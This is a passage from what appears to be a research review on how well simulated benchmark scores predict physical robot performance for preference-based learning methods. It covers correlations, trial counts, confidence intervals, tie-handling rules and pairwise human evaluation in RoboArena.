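Four policies are very few for estimating a correlation. Even if simulated and physical scores were unrelated, r would be 0.9 or more about 5% of the time. PolaRiS is more convincing than a single correlation would be because it found a high correlation in all six scenes, but it used the same four policies each time.

Combining different tasks can also raise the correlation. *WorldComposer* (2026) reports an r of 0.91 across four policies, three tasks and several levels of difficulty. If every policy scores low on a hard task both in simulation and on the robot, r rises even if the simulated scores don't show which policies are better. *WorldComposer* also reports that the rankings were preserved, which is more relevant.

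The correlation depends just as much on how widely the policies' abilities vary. Suppose their true physical success rates have a mean of 70% and a standard deviation of 10 points. Twenty trials per policy add a random error of about 10 points, so even a simulator that predicted every true rate exactly would have an r of only about 0.7 with the measured rates. If the true rates had a mean of 50% and a standard deviation of 30 points, r would be about 0.96. A simulator can therefore correlate highly with physical results across very good and very poor policies but still be unable to reliably separate two similar ones. This matters because new preference-based methods often beat older ones by small margins.

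Too few physical trials can also make a good simulator look bad. *A Practical Recipe* used five physical rollouts for each combination of policy, task and change, so each policy had only 45 rollouts per kind of change across all nine tasks. At a success rate of 50%, the standard error of the difference between two policies would be more than 10 percentage points, so the physical ranking was uncertain too.

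The policies in these studies learned mainly from physical demonstrations, and the researchers used simulation to test them. Preference-based methods usually train a policy in the same simulator that later scores it, so the policy can score higher by exploiting the simulator's errors. Li, Hsu and colleagues cite earlier work that noted this risk for navigation robots. The high correlations for PolaRiS and RoboWorld therefore may not apply to preference-based benchmarks.

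### The nearest test of preference-based methods

Ni and colleagues compared six preference-based methods on a UR5 arm but did not calculate the correlation between benchmark scores and robot performance. In the table, the Meta-World column shows their average results across six standard benchmark tasks, with five training runs per method. The other columns show averages of the door and box results given earlier.

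| Method | Meta-World | Matched simulation | Physical arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEBBLE | 53% | 80% | 34% |
| QPA | 53% | 93% | 49% |
| MRN | 54% | 84% | 50% |
| RUNE | 60% | 85% | 44% |
| MRN with RUNE | 70% | 89% | 58% |
| SENIOR (with MRN) | 97% | 98% | 84% |

The Meta-World averages correlate well with the physical ones (r = 0.94, ρ = 0.83). A random ordering of six methods would reach a ρ at least that high about 3% of the time. The matched simulation correlates slightly less well (r = 0.87, ρ = 0.71). One likely reason is that several methods had reached the maximum score on some of the simulated tasks.

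Much of this agreement comes from SENIOR. Without it, r falls to 0.65 for Meta-World and 0.69 for the matched tasks, and ρ falls to 0.70 and 0.50. SENIOR is also the method Ni and colleagues proposed. Researchers are more likely to publish a new method if it outperforms older ones both in simulation and on the robot, so published comparisons probably overstate the agreement. The older methods are a fairer test, but there are only five.

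The physical trials also used only each method's best training run, and a program generated the benchmark labels. The results offer some evidence that large gains on Meta-World carry over to a physical robot, but they don't show whether the ranking would hold with human labels or on a different robot.

Other physical studies of preference-based methods offer less evidence. Wang and colleagues compared only two methods on their arm, so the benchmark and physical rankings could only match or be reversed. *RobotArena ∞* shows why larger tests are rare, even outside preference learning. It describes recreating the same scenes in simulation and reality as very difficult, and it reports such a comparison for only one task and three policies. Two policies succeeded in both settings and one failed in both.

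### Simulated and physical margins side by side

A benchmark could rank two methods correctly and still give a poor idea of how much better one is. The table shows three cases in which researchers tested the same two methods in simulation and on hardware.

| Comparison | Simulated lead | Physical lead |
|---|---|---|
| REC over standard preference learning, drone loops | 33 points | Not measured, both flew the loops |
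| Freeform Preference Learning over overall labels, arm | 5 points on rearranging objects | 41 points, averaged over four tasks |
| SENIOR over MRN with RUNE, arm | 28 points on Meta-World, 9 points in matched simulation | 26 points |

The drone's 33-point gap is a difference in reward, expressed as a percentage of what the hand-written reward achieved. A policy can score lower on that reward and still complete the loops. The simulated score also averages three training runs, some of which may have failed completely. When a program had supplied the labels, Merk and colleagues chose the policy checkpoint with the highest simulated score for the physical flights, so a method that works in only one run out of three can have a low simulated average and still work on the physical drone.

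Freeform Preference Learning's lead in simulation is too uncertain to interpret. Torne and colleagues report success rates of 84% versus 79%, with standard errors of 9 and 6 points over three training runs. The standard error of the difference is about 11 points, roughly twice the difference. In the simulated nut-and-peg task, the method's throughput was 63% higher than with overall labels, so the apparent size of the gain depends heavily on the simulated task.

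The ranking of methods also changed between simulation and the physical arm. On simulated rearrangement, policies trained on overall labels succeeded 79% of the time and those trained by filtered imitation 9%. On the physical arm, overall labels averaged 34% and filtered imitation 37%.

The simulated and physical tasks were different, so none of this shows that the simulation results were misleading. Separating the effect of the task from the effect of the hardware would require testing the same trained policies on the same tasks, with the same measure, both in simulation and on physical robots.

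### How many physical trials a comparison needs

A policy that succeeds in all ten of its trials may still fail fairly often. The Wilson interval is a standard way to calculate the range of true success rates that fit a result. When all n trials succeed, the 95% interval runs from

n / (n + 3.84)

to 1. Ten successes in ten trials therefore give a range of 72% to 100%, and five in five give 57% to 100%. Many of the robot results described earlier rest on 5 to 20 trials per method.

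Intervals are also wide for intermediate success rates. Wang and colleagues' method stacked cubes in 7 of 10 trials, which gives an interval of 40% to 89%. The older method succeeded in 2 of 10, which gives 6% to 51%. These intervals overlap, but the methods may still differ. If they were equally good, a gap at least this large would occur about 7% of the time. The container task showed a similar gap, which strengthens the case for a real difference.

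To plan a comparison, researchers choose a significance level, usually 5%, and a power, which is the chance of detecting a difference that really exists. With 80% power, the number of trials per method is roughly

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the true success rates.

| True success rates | Trials needed per method |
|---|---|
| 37% and 75% | 23 |
| 50% and 80% | 36 |
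| 70% and 80% | 290 |
| 79% and 84% | 940 |

Freeform Preference Learning beat filtered imitation by 38 points on physical robots, a gap large enough to detect with about 20 trials. Detecting a typical benchmark gain of a few points would take hundreds. Testing six methods 290 times each on a single task takes 1,740 trials, or 87 hours at three minutes per trial.

These numbers apply to two fixed policies. Claims about training methods also require several training runs, because another run of the same method may produce a better or worse policy. More trials of one policy would measure that policy more precisely but would not show how well the method typically performs.

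### What success rates leave out

Success rates discard information from many of these trials because they count all successes equally. If two robots both set the table, they tie, even if one dropped the plates. In the peeling experiment, the success rate on potatoes rose by only one success in five trials, while the quality scores showed a clearer improvement.

Diaz (2026), in *Offline Preference-Based Trajectory Evaluation*, measured how often two systems tie on the same task. The tests covered AI agents that write software, play text games or perform office tasks, as well as some simple reinforcement learning environments. About 75% of comparisons were ties when only success counted. Comparing the progress of each attempt over time reduced the ties to about 35%. At those rates, 20 paired trials would give 13 comparisons that separate the two systems instead of 5.

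Reporting the average time alongside the success rate doesn't fully solve the problem. In Diaz's example, system A completes all five tasks in an average of 7.2 steps, and system B completes four in an average of 7.75. A looks better on both measures, yet B is faster on each of the four tasks it completes. A's average is lower only because it includes a very quick success on the task B failed.

Diaz proposes several rules for deciding which attempt is better. The most cautious one prefers a success to a failure and uses speed only to break ties. Another compares how quickly two attempts reach each level of progress:

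preference for A = Σ (width of the progress step) × (+1 if A reached it first, −1 if B did, 0 if neither was first).

Suppose two robots each have to place four items on a table. Robot A places three items faster than robot B but drops the fourth, while B places all four. Each item is a quarter of the task, so A scores 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5 and wins. Under the cautious rule, B wins because only B finished. Someone has to decide which rule fits the job before seeing the results.

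Both rules also favour speed, but a faster robot is not always better. An arm that slams a plate down may finish before one that places it gently. Human judgements can cover qualities that completion time does not measure. Diaz did not test physical robots, where someone would also need to record when the robot reached each level of progress.

### Using human preferences to rank policies

*RoboArena* uses pairwise human preferences to evaluate policies rather than to train them. An evaluator at one of seven universities sets up any scene and task, then runs two policies from closely matched starting conditions without knowing which policies they are. The evaluator gives each a progress score from 0 to 100, says which was better and explains why.

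In the simplest version, the software then fits the Bradley-Terry formula to these choices, using one ability score per policy instead of a segment's summed reward. RoboArena's version also estimates how hard different kinds of task are and how well each policy suits them. This helps because a task that is too easy or too hard for both policies provides little evidence of which is better.

To check the rankings, the researchers ran all seven policies on the tasks from 612 comparisons, a total of 4,284 physical rollouts. The preference rankings matched the resulting average scores better than a conventional evaluation with 17 fixed tasks and 44 rollouts per policy did. About 100 comparisons, or 200 rollouts (about 29 per policy), were enough for a good ranking. The check somewhat favours RoboArena, because the reference scores came from the same scenes and tasks as the preferences, while the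 conventional evaluation used its own.

Evaluators often preferred one of two policies that had made equal progress. Preferences are therefore useful for judging policies trained on human feedback, which is often meant to improve how a robot moves. However, a preference shows only which policy is better, and both may be too unreliable to use, so RoboArena recommends reporting progress scores as well.
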